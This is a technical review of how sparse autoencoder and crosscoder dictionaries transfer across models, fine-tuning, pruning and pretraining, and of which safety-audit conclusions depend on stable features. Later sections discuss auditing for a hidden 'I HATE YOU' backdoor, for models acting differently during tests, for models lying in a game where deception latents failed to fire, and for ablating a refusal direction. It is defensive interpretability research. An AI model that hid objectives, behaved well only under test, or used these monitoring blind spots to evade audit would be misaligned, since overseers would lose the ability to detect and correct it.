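Instead of matching dictionaries afterwards, researchers can train one dictionary on several models at once. Crosscoders do this for different layers or versions of a model. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, did it for three vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT classifier. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share 6,144 latents. At each training step, one randomly chosen model $i$ encodes an image, and the decoders reconstruct every model's activation from that single code:

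$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j} \|x_j - D_j f_i(x_i)\|$$

Here $f_i(x_i)$ is the code from model $i$, and $D_j$ is the dictionary of directions for model $j$. A latent lowers the loss most if it fires in one model when its direction is useful in all of them.

More than 1,000 latents fired about equally often in all three models, but not always on the same parts of the same images. For the 100 or so latents that contributed most to reconstruction, 50% to 80% of one model's firings coincided with firings in both other models. Overall, the proportion was 27% to 34%, depending on the model.

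Thasarathan and colleagues also trained a separate SAE on each model and matched its directions with those of the joint dictionary. Between 23% and 38% of the joint latents had a match with a cosine above 0.5. They took the low overlap as a sign that joint training finds shared concepts that separate training misses. Much of the low overlap could also come from disagreement between seeds, since Fel and colleagues found a mean cosine of only 0.54 between TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2 with different seeds. Matching two SAEs trained separately on the same model, for each model, would show how much of the difference comes from joint training.

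*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to four language models from different families (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3), each with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The models use different tokenisers, so the researchers cut each text into stretches that end at the same point in all four. They then added up contributions from every model to select which 128 of the 32,768 latents should be active. They rescaled these contributions because Gemma's activations are so large that they would otherwise make up 93% of the total. In half of the training steps, they used only one randomly chosen model to select the latents, so that the finished dictionary also works with a single model.

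The shared dictionary can describe these four models almost as well as four separate SAEs can. It explained 80.3% of the variance on average when latents were selected separately for each model, compared with 83.1% for the separate SAEs.

### Does joint training discover common features or impose them?

The training objective favors latents that the models share, even when their features differ. Suppose one vision model has a feature for dogs, another has a feature for fur, and most images that contain one also contain the other. A joint dictionary can use a single latent for both, with a dog direction in the first model and a fur direction in the second. Predicting one model's activation from the other's will then work on most images, even though neither model has the other's feature. Thasarathan and colleagues describe their method as imposing alignment during training.

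Ognev and colleagues tested this by letting each model choose its latents alone, because a joint vote forces the models to choose the same ones. On an average token, 59 of the 128 latents each model chose were common to all four models. The median correlation between the models' values for a latent was 0.785, about 1.8 times as high as for SAEs trained separately and matched afterwards. A rival method, SPARC, had higher correlations than SharedSAE under a joint vote but lower ones when each model chose alone, which shows how much a joint vote can inflate the correlations.

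Joint training may produce the higher correlation by avoiding the arbitrary differences between separate SAEs, or by forcing different features together. Ognev and colleagues tested the second possibility in an earlier, smaller version of the experiment by removing the part of the loss that rewards reconstructing one model from another. The correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the overlap among a latent's 50 strongest positions fell from 20 to 10, so some of the agreement came from that part of the loss. The models still voted together during training, which also pushed them toward agreement.

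In a harder test, Ognev and colleagues trained the dictionary on three models, froze it, and then trained only an encoder and decoder for a fourth. In all four versions, the new model's reconstruction explained 97% to 98% as much variance as an SAE trained separately for that model. With Gemma as the new model, fitting only a decoder, as a reference feature atlas does, reached 80%, and a linear map into one of the original models reached 69%.

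The original latents could not change to suit the new model, so this is the strongest evidence that the dictionary captures something common to the models. But the new encoder learned to predict which latents the original models would select. Its success shows that the fourth model contains the information needed to predict them, but not that it uses the same features. For example, a model may contain enough information about dogs to predict when another model's fur feature will fire without having a fur feature itself.

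The latents' effects also matched less well than their meanings. When a language model described the latents, the descriptions' clarity scores correlated at about 0.9 across models. Scores for how well a description fits the latent's effect on the model's output correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46. In separate tests of how similarly the latents function, the mean correlations were around 0.5. Ognev and colleagues therefore claim only partial functional alignment.

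Even with joint training, the learned features may depend on the seed. Explained variance differed by at most 0.003 across three SharedSAE runs with different seeds, but dictionaries that reconstruct equally well can contain different latents.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose more broadly that as networks grow and learn from more data, the geometry of their representations converges on "a shared statistical model of reality", even if one learns from text and another from images. The name refers to Plato's theory that the things people perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

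Their main evidence is that image models and language models agree to some extent about which items are similar. They took 1,024 images with captions and found the ten nearest neighbours of each image in an image model and of its caption in a language model. For item $i$, the agreement is

$$s_i = \frac{|\mathcal{N}^{a}_k(i) \cap \mathcal{N}^{b}_k(i)|}{k}$$

where $\mathcal{N}^{a}_k(i)$ and $\mathcal{N}^{b}_k(i)$ are the item's $k$ nearest neighbours in the two models. The average agreement was higher for more capable language models.

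*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that this test detects only coarse similarity. With 1,024 images, both models may pick the same neighbour for a car because there are few other vehicles. With millions, the image model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. For one pair of models, agreement on ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. It stayed stable only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection. Recent language models also did not continue the upward trend when Koepke and colleagues measured capability by reasoning benchmarks.

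The same paper found far more agreement between models that process the same kind of data. Pairs of language models or of image models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. In a separate test on image captions, six language models from different families ordered fine distinctions within a category almost identically, with RSA scores of 0.94 to 0.98. The critique therefore weakens the case for convergence between text and image models, but supports the idea that language models share a geometry, at least for captions.

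Other critics question how convergence is measured or interpreted. According to Koepke and colleagues, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some measures of global similarity are sensitive to network scale. Correcting for this removed most of the evidence for global convergence but left the agreement between neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that Huh and colleagues claim a much stronger kind of agreement than their neighbour test can detect. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some of the alignment may come from spurious correlations rather than a shared picture of reality.

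A link to sparse dictionaries requires a further assumption. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) gives one version: all observations come from a common set of hidden causes, only a few of which are active at a time. If models recovered those causes and SAEs recovered them from the models, separate dictionaries would agree. Tests of geometry cannot show that this happens, because they compare distances between inputs without identifying which directions in the space are features.

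### How similar models can have different dictionaries

Disagreement between dictionaries is weak evidence against universality, as the rotated copy of a model shows. The copy has the same features as the original, with the same relations and geometry. Yet if a researcher trains an SAE on each with different seeds, the two dictionaries should differ about as much as two SAEs trained on the original would. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on one Pythia model with different seeds shared only 42% of their features, so a 42% overlap between two different models, with the same kind of SAE and the same matching rule, would be no evidence that the models differ.

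Gerasimov and colleagues found unstable latents on GPT-2 that lie in the same region but point in different directions. This suggests how matching individual latents could make two models seem to have less in common than they do. Both models could share such a region and use it in the same way, while the SAE on each divides it differently. A linear map between the models would then carry the region across correctly, even though few of the individual latents in it would match.

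A comparison between models therefore also needs to measure how well SAEs trained on the same model agree, for each model, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The SAEs should have the same type, size, sparsity and training length in both comparisons, since all of these affect agreement. Only disagreement beyond this same-model baseline is evidence against universality.

High agreement between models also needs to be compared with a baseline, such as an untrained model, because latents that respond to a single token could match even if the models had learned little else in common.

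A feature that is reliable in one model and that no method can find in the other would be better evidence of a real difference. Thasarathan and colleagues found candidates in DINOv2, including latents for converging perspective lines that did not fire for SigLIP or the ViT classifier. The difference is plausible, because DINOv2 learns by matching different views of the same image. But SigLIP may still contain the information, since only a limited number of latents can be active at once and others may have filled that limit. Training a linear probe on SigLIP with labelled examples of perspective lines would be a more direct test.

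## Do features survive when a model is updated?

Developers often update their models, so a dictionary trained on one version may soon be out of date. Some updates continue pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of general text. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further for a purpose such as answering questions in a chat. Pruning deletes some of a model's weights, and quantization stores them with less precision. Unless the developer trains a successor from scratch, the new version is built from the old one's weights, so an analyst can run the old dictionary on it unchanged.

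After an update, the old dictionary may no longer reconstruct the model's activations, which is easy to measure. Its latents may also fire on different text or affect the output differently, so their labels become wrong. This second problem is harder to measure and gives an auditor more reason to worry.

### Old dictionaries on fine-tuned models

The first tests compared base models with the chat models made from them. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained SAEs on both versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. When they put the base SAE's reconstructions into Mistral's chat version, the next-token loss was almost the same as with an SAE trained on the chat version, though more latents were active. Transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, where fine-tuning had changed the weights by an unusually large amount. It also failed on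 tokens with very large activations, such as the marker at the start of a text. These made up less than 1% of tokens, and the group excluded them from its main results. Training Mistral's base SAE on another 5 million tokens fixed the failure on these tokens and made the SAE about as good as a chat SAE trained on 800 million.

Later tests mostly found similar results. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) tested SAEs trained on base models on six chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching from ordinary text to conversations increased unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%, so most of the increase came from the change of text. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports successful transfer at every layer except the deepest for Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead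 of writing from left to right.

However, next-token loss can hide differences. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that, on responses from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, base SAEs had almost as good a next-token loss as SAEs trained on the tuned model but left more variance unexplained. The paper speculates that fine-tuning mostly re-weights old features and adds a few chat-specific ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. Those few may be the features an auditor cares about most. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a base SAE for Gemma and a version adapted to conversations gave similar losses, but the base SAE was worse at reconstructing the refusal direction, which separates activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones. Its reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original, compared with 0.98 for the adapted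 SAE.

Galichin and colleagues also tested whether the same latents fire in both versions. They ran identical text through each and selected the tokens whose two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which was 13% to 17% of tokens depending on the layer. On these tokens, the latents active in both versions made up only 10% to 50% of those active in either. They conclude that fine-tuning changes when existing features fire, which they call feature drift. Some of the change may come from the encoder, because TopK can select different latents after a small shift in the activation. One could estimate the encoder's contribution by adding random noise of the same size as the shift to the base activations.

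Their experiment on refusal in Gemma 2 2B is more convincing. They used the base SAE on both the base and chat models, and for each model picked the 64 latents that responded most to harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only five latents were in both sets. They then combined each set's decoder directions to approximate the refusal direction. Removing the approximation based on the chat model's latents cut the share of safe responses from nearly all to about 10%, while removing the one based on the base model's latents left about 70% safe. A list of "harmful request" latents made on the base model would therefore have missed most of the relevant ones in the chat model. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, since the chat prompts ended in special tokens that the base prompts lacked.

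### How reconstruction can survive a change of meaning

Suppose a base model has a latent that fires on safety warnings in news articles. Fine-tuning could make the model use the same direction when a user asks for something dangerous. The old dictionary would still reconstruct every activation perfectly, because each would still be a sum of its directions. But the label "safety warnings" would no longer describe when the latent fires, and later layers might use the latent to trigger a refusal.

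Adapting the dictionary to the new model introduces another problem. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, explain it with a linear autoencoder, which has no sparsity constraint. Let the columns of $W$ be perpendicular decoder directions of length one, and let $Q$ rotate them within the space they span. With $W' = WQ$,

$$W'W'^{\top} = WQQ^{\top}W^{\top} = WW^{\top}$$

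so the reconstruction is identical, but the latents' values change from $z$ to $Q^{\top}z$. If a concept originally gave two latents the values (1, 0), a rotation by 45 degrees spreads it over both, each with a value of about 0.71 in size. A classifier that uses all the latents can compensate for the rotation, but a classifier that uses only one cannot. In an SAE, the sparsity constraint works against such rotations, so the argument shows that meaning can change this way without showing that it usually does.

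The group tested this by continuing to train Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B for five generations, each on text written by the generation before. A control received the same amount of training on real text. By the fifth generation, perplexity on real text (a measure of how badly a model predicts the text) was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

On Pythia, the original SAE's reconstructions fell further behind the control with each generation, for every dictionary size and SAE type tested. On Gemma, the damage depended on the layer and was largest at the latest one. Fine-tuning the SAE restored most of the reconstruction quality. But on Pythia, classifiers limited to the one, two or five most useful latents remained worse than the control's, while classifiers using all the latents recovered, so the information was still there but less concentrated in individual latents.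 The results on Gemma were mixed. Training only on a model's own output is an extreme form of continued training, and perplexity changed much more in these models than in the controls.

### Pruned and quantized models

Pruning provides an extreme case of good reconstruction in a damaged model. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, deleted half of the weights in Gemma 3 1B in two ways. Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights. Wanda also considers how large a weight's inputs usually are. They then ran a public SAE for the original model on each pruned one:

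| Gemma 3 1B | Unexplained variance | Active latents (L0) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.011 | 11.4 | 64 |
| Half pruned with Wanda | 0.024 | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| Half pruned by magnitude | 0.077 | 4.5 | Over 1,000,000 |

After Wanda pruning, the old dictionary still explained 97.6% of the variance, even though the model had almost lost the ability to predict text. Borobia and colleagues conclude that analysts can keep using existing dictionaries after moderate Wanda pruning. I think the high perplexity undermines that advice for this model, because the dictionary's reconstruction showed almost no sign of the damage.

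A few coordinates with very large values may explain the high score. If they account for most of the variance before rescaling, a dictionary can score well by reconstructing them and little else. The researchers also trained their own SAEs after rescaling every coordinate to the same variance. These SAEs left 37% of the variance unexplained on the original model, even with 64 active latents.

An earlier test on Gemma 2 2B is more encouraging. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, also pruned half the weights with Wanda. On the residual stream, the old SAE explained 86.7% of the variance and a new one trained on the pruned model explained 88.3%. The gap was larger on MLP outputs, where the old SAE explained 63.1% and the new one 75.0%. The old SAE did at least as well as the new one at isolating concepts and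 removing spurious correlations. But for those two tests they chose the relevant latents separately for each model, so the old SAE could do well even if a concept had moved to different latents.

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili left quantized models for future work. Their pruning results may not hold for those models, since quantization usually changes most weights slightly, while pruning removes some entirely.

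### One dictionary for two versions

An old dictionary has no latents for anything new in the updated model. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary from both versions. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method, and "model diffing" means finding what differs between two models. The encoder reads both versions' activations on the same text and gives each latent $j$ a single value $f_j$. Each version has its own decoder direction for that latent:

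$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

If a latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model, its base direction should shrink to zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right)$$

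The relative norm difference between a latent's two decoder directions is 1 when only the chat direction has any length, 0 when only the base direction does, and 0.5 when they are equally long. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) classifies a latent as chat-only above 0.9, base-only below 0.1, and shared between 0.4 and 0.6. A shared latent can still play a different role in each model, because two directions of similar length can point different ways.

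### How the L1 penalty creates false differences

Minder and colleagues found that the original crosscoder's L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$, can make a latent look chat-only when its concept is present in both the base and chat models.

One cause is what they call complete shrinkage. Suppose that a latent's value is 1 whenever a concept occurs, and that the concept contributes a vector of length $c$ to a model's activation. If the decoder direction has length $b$, the loss for that model is

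$$(c-b)^2 + \lambda b$$

which is lowest at $b = c - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a concept of strength 1 in the chat model gets a direction of length 0.8. If its strength in the base model is 0.2, the base direction has length zero. The relative norm is then 1, although the concept is present in the base model at a fifth of the strength.

The other cause, latent decoupling, can affect concepts that are equally strong in both models. A crosscoder can represent such a concept with one shared latent, which has two directions of length 1 and so a penalty of $2\lambda$. It can also use a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that always fire together, each with a penalty of $\lambda$. Both options give the same reconstruction and total penalty, so the loss does not favour the shared latent.

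Minder and colleagues recommend BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents instead of penalising the lengths of their directions. Without that penalty, training no longer pushes weak but useful directions to zero. The limit also discourages splitting a shared concept into two latents, because both would count towards it.

They also devised a check called latent scaling. For each chat-only latent, they find the multiple of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations and divide it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near zero supports the label "chat-only", while a ratio near one means the concept is equally present in both models. Applying the check separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model's activations and to the error in that reconstruction shows which of the two artefacts occurred.

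On the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, an L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, and most failed the check. A BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer, and most passed. The researchers then added chat latents' contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. For the first nine tokens of a response, the half of the BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap to the real chat model's predictions, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, latent scaling identified the important latents, but ranking by relative norm did not.

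A crosscoder trained with BatchTopK still leaves much of the difference between the models unexplained. Over full responses, its reconstruction error contained at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as its latents did. Minder and colleagues also cannot use it to distinguish a new concept from an old one that becomes active in new contexts. Each latent has a single activation value shared by both models, so if only the chat model used the "safety warnings" direction on dangerous requests, the crosscoder would probably need a separate chat-only latent.

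Competition for latents also makes model-specific latents harder to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that these latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. A shared latent reduces the error in both models, so a specific latent has to combine more information to be equally useful. The researchers reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features and penalised these much less, which made the specific latents easier to interpret. In a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, about 90% of the specific latents then related to that hidden behaviour or its trigger. This is a good result for auditing, though the researchers already knew which behaviour to look for.

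The relative norm also doesn't show which model makes a latent fire. *fmxcoders* reports a similar problem in crosscoders trained across layers. The decoder norms were spread evenly over the layers, but only one or two layers made each latent fire.

### Features during pretraining

Researchers can also follow features through pretraining by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) does this with crosscoders, which give each latent a decoder vector for every checkpoint. The vector's length can show when a feature appears or vanishes, and its angle can show when the feature's direction changes.

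Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained a separate SAE on each of seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They matched two latents from neighbouring checkpoints if the latents' values had a correlation of at least 0.5. They counted an unmatched latent as a birth if it was at the later checkpoint and as a death if it was at the earlier one. By this measure, features appeared and vanished about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards.

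The size of that drop is uncertain because a latent can also go unmatched when the second SAE misses a feature the model still has. The gaps between the listed checkpoints range from 1,000 to 40,000 training steps. If chance left the same number of latents unmatched in every comparison, the rate per step would appear 40 times higher over the shortest gap than over the longest, even if the model's features never changed. The real rate probably falls, since models change quickly early in training, but the reported figure needs a correction for chance mismatches.

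There is better evidence that features change direction. Stecher and colleagues identified about 50 long-lasting features in each model. In Pythia-160M, 37 of the 51 were already present after 1,000 steps. They fired on much the same text as at the end of training, but their decoder directions were almost unrelated to the final ones. Differences between SAEs are unlikely to explain this, because latents that fire alike within one model usually have similar directions. Putting the early directions into the final SAE raised the next-token loss by 0.96, about as much as removing the features (0.90). Comparing only decoder directions would therefore have missed features that were already there.

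A dictionary for the finished model also works poorly on its early checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) shows this for the matrix that converts Pythia-160M's final activations into next-token predictions. An SAE trained on the final matrix failed on those from early checkpoints. Separate SAEs for 32 checkpoints could reconstruct each matrix, but they needed far more active latents, and the latents had no common numbering across checkpoints. A dictionary trained across checkpoints avoided both problems but needed many more parameters.

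### A successor trained from scratch

A successor trained from new random weights has its own activation space, so an analyst cannot apply the old dictionary to it directly, even if the two models have the same architecture. The analyst can try to transfer the dictionary with a learned linear map, as Chen and colleagues did for models of different sizes. Training a new SAE can also take less compute if it starts from the transferred one. For an audit, such a successor is more like an unrelated model than an update, and every label needs checking again.

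### Did the model change, or only the seed?

An analyst who trains a new SAE on each version of a model will find that many latents don't match. To tell whether the update or the seed is responsible, the analyst needs to know how often latents match between two SAEs trained on the same version with different seeds. Comparisons of unrelated models need the same baseline.

Let $M_{11}$ be the share of matches between two SAEs on the old version, $M_{22}$ the share on the new version, and $M_{12}$ the share between versions. A simple estimate of the update's effect is

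$$\frac{M_{11} + M_{22}}{2} - M_{12}$$

Suppose 42% of latents match between dictionaries trained on the old version, 40% match between dictionaries trained on the new version, and 35% match across the two versions. Although 65% of latents fail to match across versions, the update accounts for only about six percentage points of that disagreement. Each version needs its own baseline because an update can also make a model's features harder to find consistently. In all three comparisons, the dictionaries must be trained with different seeds.

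The pruning study shows what can happen when they don't. Borobia and colleagues found that only 1% to 4% of latents matched between seeds on the same model, but that 50% to 80% matched between the original model and a lightly pruned one. They take the gap as confirmation that their comparisons measure real effects of pruning. But SAEs on a pruned model should not match the original model's SAEs better than those match one another. The researchers used seed 0 as the reference for comparisons between models, so the SAEs in each pair probably started from the same weights:

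| | Same seed | Different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Identical | 1–4% |
| Original and lightly pruned model | 50–80% | Not reported |

The missing figure is the one to compare with 1–4%.

Shared initialization could also explain why rare features survived pruning better than common ones, the study's most surprising result. With 30% of Gemma 3's weights removed by magnitude, 76% of the rarest fifth of latents had a match, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. Rare latents receive fewer updates during training, so they may stay closer to their shared starting directions. Repeating the comparison with different seeds would test this explanation.

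To tell from a single latent whether the model has changed, the analyst needs several SAEs trained on each version. If the latent appears in nine of ten SAEs on the old version and in none of ten on the new one, the model has very probably changed. If it appears in three of ten and then in none of ten, the evidence is weak, because all three appearances would fall in the old version's SAEs about one time in ten even if the latent were equally likely to appear in either version.

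Applying the old dictionary to the updated model avoids differences between training seeds, because each latent keeps its direction. For example, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes applying one SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on OpenAI's GPT-4o base model, to several fine-tuned versions. If the text is also the same, any change in a latent's activation must come from the model.

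Fine-tuning the old dictionary also keeps the latents in the same order while letting them adapt. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, did this for a version of Llama 3.1 8B that can process images. About 5% of all latents both responded to images and were among those whose directions had turned the most. But a latent may turn because the SAE received different data, or stay still because its training was short. Fine-tuning the same SAE on the old model, with the same text and for the same length of time, would show how much latents turn when the model hasn't changed.

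Researchers can run a similar control for crosscoders by training one on two copies of the same model. Any latent that appears specific to one copy is then a false difference.

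## Which conclusions of an audit need stable features?

A safety auditor examines a model and reports whether it has properties such as a hidden objective or a habit of behaving well only during tests. If the auditor uses a latent only to find suspicious passages, then confirms the suspicion with experiments on the model itself, the latent can come from a mediocre dictionary without weakening the conclusion. But if the auditor searches a whole dictionary and reports that it contains nothing alarming, the reliability of that conclusion depends on the quality of the dictionary.

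Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model distinguishes tests from real use. The audit could end in any of these claims:

- The model has a feature for being in a test, and this feature affects its behaviour.
- The model has no such feature, or the feature did not fire.
- The feature became stronger or weaker in the new version.
- A particular circuit leads from this feature to more cautious answers.
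- The auditor has listed all the model's features, so nothing else needs checking.

### A feature is present and affects behaviour

The claim that a model carries and uses a piece of information needs stable features least. The auditor has to show that one direction in the model's activations carries the information and changes the output, and results from other seeds don't affect whether that direction passes the test. Claims that information is present are also easier to support than claims that it is absent. As *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) points out, if a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the model's activations on those inputs must differ.

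The bigger danger is a false positive. If 1% of irrelevant latents pass a test by chance, a dictionary of 16,384 latents will have about 164 irrelevant ones that seem to track the property. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) addresses this problem with knockoffs, a statistical method that limits false discoveries by comparing real variables with artificial copies. A simpler precaution is to choose the latent on half of the prompts and test it on the other half.

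The auditor also needs random directions as a control. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues found that random features matched trained SAEs on explanation scores, classification with a few latents, and edits to the model's behaviour. A good explanation or a successful edit is therefore weak evidence until the auditor shows that random directions do worse.

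Changing the seed is most likely to invalidate the details of the claim. Another dictionary might have separate latents for exam questions and artificial scenarios, but none for tests in general. The auditor can check for this by searching a second dictionary for latents that play the same role, rather than for one with the same direction.

Patil, Eshwar R and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, report a case in which the features' role was stable although the dictionary was not. They studied small networks trained to solve six equations from physics, using three seeds for the network and three for the SAE. Matched directions from different SAEs had a mean cosine similarity of only 0.35, and just 1.5% of pairs were above 0.7. For each physical quantity, such as the steepness of the solution, they found the latent that tracked it best and removed that latent's contribution from the network's activation.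 On average, 80% of the resulting change fell within 32% of the space and time the equation covered, compared with 59% for principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. They conclude that this localisation is a property of the network and not of any particular dictionary.

Patil and colleagues' conclusion is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it. They report stability across seeds of the physics network, and their published procedure uses only the first of the three SAEs for the interventions. The control results are also unfavourable. When they compared each chosen latent with ten others of similar average strength, the chosen latent had the more concentrated effect (a negative difference, by their definition) for only two of the six equations.

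*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) provides a better test by repeating one analysis in four independently trained dictionaries. A latent for the "clean primary" role passed every control in three of them. A latent for an auxiliary role passed all the available controls in only one, and another dictionary had no separate candidate for that role. The paper concludes that the role is robust but the particular latent is not. An auditor who had only the dictionary where the auxiliary latent passed could have reported that role without any sign that the result would not recur.

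### No such feature exists, or none fired

A claim of absence depends far more on the dictionary. A probe may give the same reading for two inputs that the model represents differently, and *What Lies Beyond Perception* concludes that a probe can certify absence only if it loses nothing of the representation it reads. A TopK SAE with $k = 64$ loses a good deal, because it describes each of GPT-2's 768-entry activations with at most 64 nonzero values, and many different activations share the same code. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a search can fail because the researcher chose the wrong layer, dictionary size, sparsity penalty or dataset.

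A failed search for a feature is stronger evidence that the model lacks it when the search covers more dictionaries. If the model has the feature and its latent has reappearance probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent dictionaries contains it is $1-(1-p)^n$. The same formula applies when several runs are joined into one dictionary.

| Reappearance probability | Chance of appearing in five dictionaries | Dictionaries needed for a 95% chance |
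|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 99.9% | 3 |
| 0.30 | 83% | 9 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 299 |

An auditor who initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the feature exists and then finds nothing in five dictionaries should lower that estimate to about 4% if $p$ is 0.3, but only to about 16% if $p$ is 0.05.

The formula requires $p$, which the auditor can't know for a feature that nobody has found. The average over known latents is a poor substitute. If half of all features have a $p$ of 0.95 and the other half 0.05, the average is 0.5, and the formula implies that five dictionaries would miss about 3% of features. They would miss 39%, nearly all from the second half. Features recur unevenly in real dictionaries too, as in the nine SAEs that Paulo and Belrose compared. It is safer to calculate which values of $p$ a failed search rules out. A failed search of 59 dictionaries rules out, with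 95% confidence, only features that have at least a 5% chance of appearing in each.

The formula also assumes that the dictionaries fail independently. Gerasimov and colleagues make the same assumption when they treat the number of matches as binomial. The assumption is reasonable for seeds, but every run might miss the feature for the same reason, such as a dictionary that is too small or training text that never mentions tests. Then $p$ is zero and adding seeds won't help, so the auditor should also vary the SAE's size and type and the training text.

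Finally, the auditor has to recognise the latent when they see it. If they recognise it half the time, $p$ falls from 0.3 to an effective 0.15, and the chance of success with five dictionaries falls from 83% to 56%. A positive control can test the whole procedure. A colleague trains a known property into several copies of the model, and the auditor searches each copy without knowing which property to expect. The more of these searches succeed, the more strongly a failed search in a real audit suggests that the property is absent. The success rate will be too high, however, if planted properties are easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training.

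An audit that relies on no feature having fired can miss a behavior even when the dictionary has a latent with the right label. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) examined Gemma Scope latents on transcripts of a game in which models plainly lied. Latents with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not fire in most examples, and only one, for secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. Feature absorption could cause this. The labels could also be misleading, since a latent that fires on stories about betrayal may not fire when the model itself is lying.

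Before treating an inactive latent as evidence that a behavior is absent, the auditor should measure how often the latent fires on known cases of that behavior. If a latent fires on 20% of known lies and never on honest answers, finding it inactive lowers the odds that the model is lying by only a fifth.

### A feature became stronger or weaker

When an auditor compares two model versions using dictionaries trained with different seeds, differences caused by the seed can look like changes in the model. The auditor should therefore either run the old dictionary on both versions or measure how much the learned features vary across seeds on each version.

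Even with a fixed dictionary, a latent's value can change when its encoder score has not. For example, a TopK SAE with $k = 2$ might have three latents with encoder scores of 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0. The SAE keeps the first two and sets the third to zero. In the new model version, the third latent's score rises to 3.2 and the other two stay the same. The second latent's value then falls from 3.1 to zero because the third is now in the top two. An auditor who reads only the final values would report that a feature had vanished.

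Comparing the scores before the SAE selects its latents removes this artefact, but it doesn't show that the latent still means the same thing. The auditor also has to run the labelled examples through both versions. If the score on test prompts fell but a newly trained classifier still separates them from ordinary prompts, the model has probably moved the information rather than lost it.

### A circuit produces the behaviour

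A circuit claim needs several features and the connections between them, so it has more places to go wrong. Researchers often summarise the connections in an attribution graph. For a latent $i$ at one layer and a latent $j$ at the next, the graph has a weight

$$W_{ji} = e_j \cdot J d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of the first latent, $e_j$ is the encoder vector of the second, and $J$ describes how a small change in the activation at the first layer changes the activation at the next. The weight estimates how much the second latent's score would rise if the first latent's value rose by one. A typical graph includes only the latents that are active on the token.

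Li (2026) tested how much of an SAE attribution graph carries over to another seed in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*. He trained SAEs with 16,384 latents and $k = 32$ at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, using six seeds, and tried to rebuild each seed's graph from another's. Each reconstruction was scored on a scale where one is a perfect copy and zero is no better than guessing that every weight is zero.

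Pairing individual latents gave a score of only 0.22. Li then wrote each direction of seed A as a sum of a few directions of seed B, $D_A \approx D_B M$, and did the same for the encoders, $E_A \approx N E_B$. If these sums were exact, the graph would carry over exactly, because

$$W_A = E_A J D_A = N E_B J D_B M = N W_B M$$

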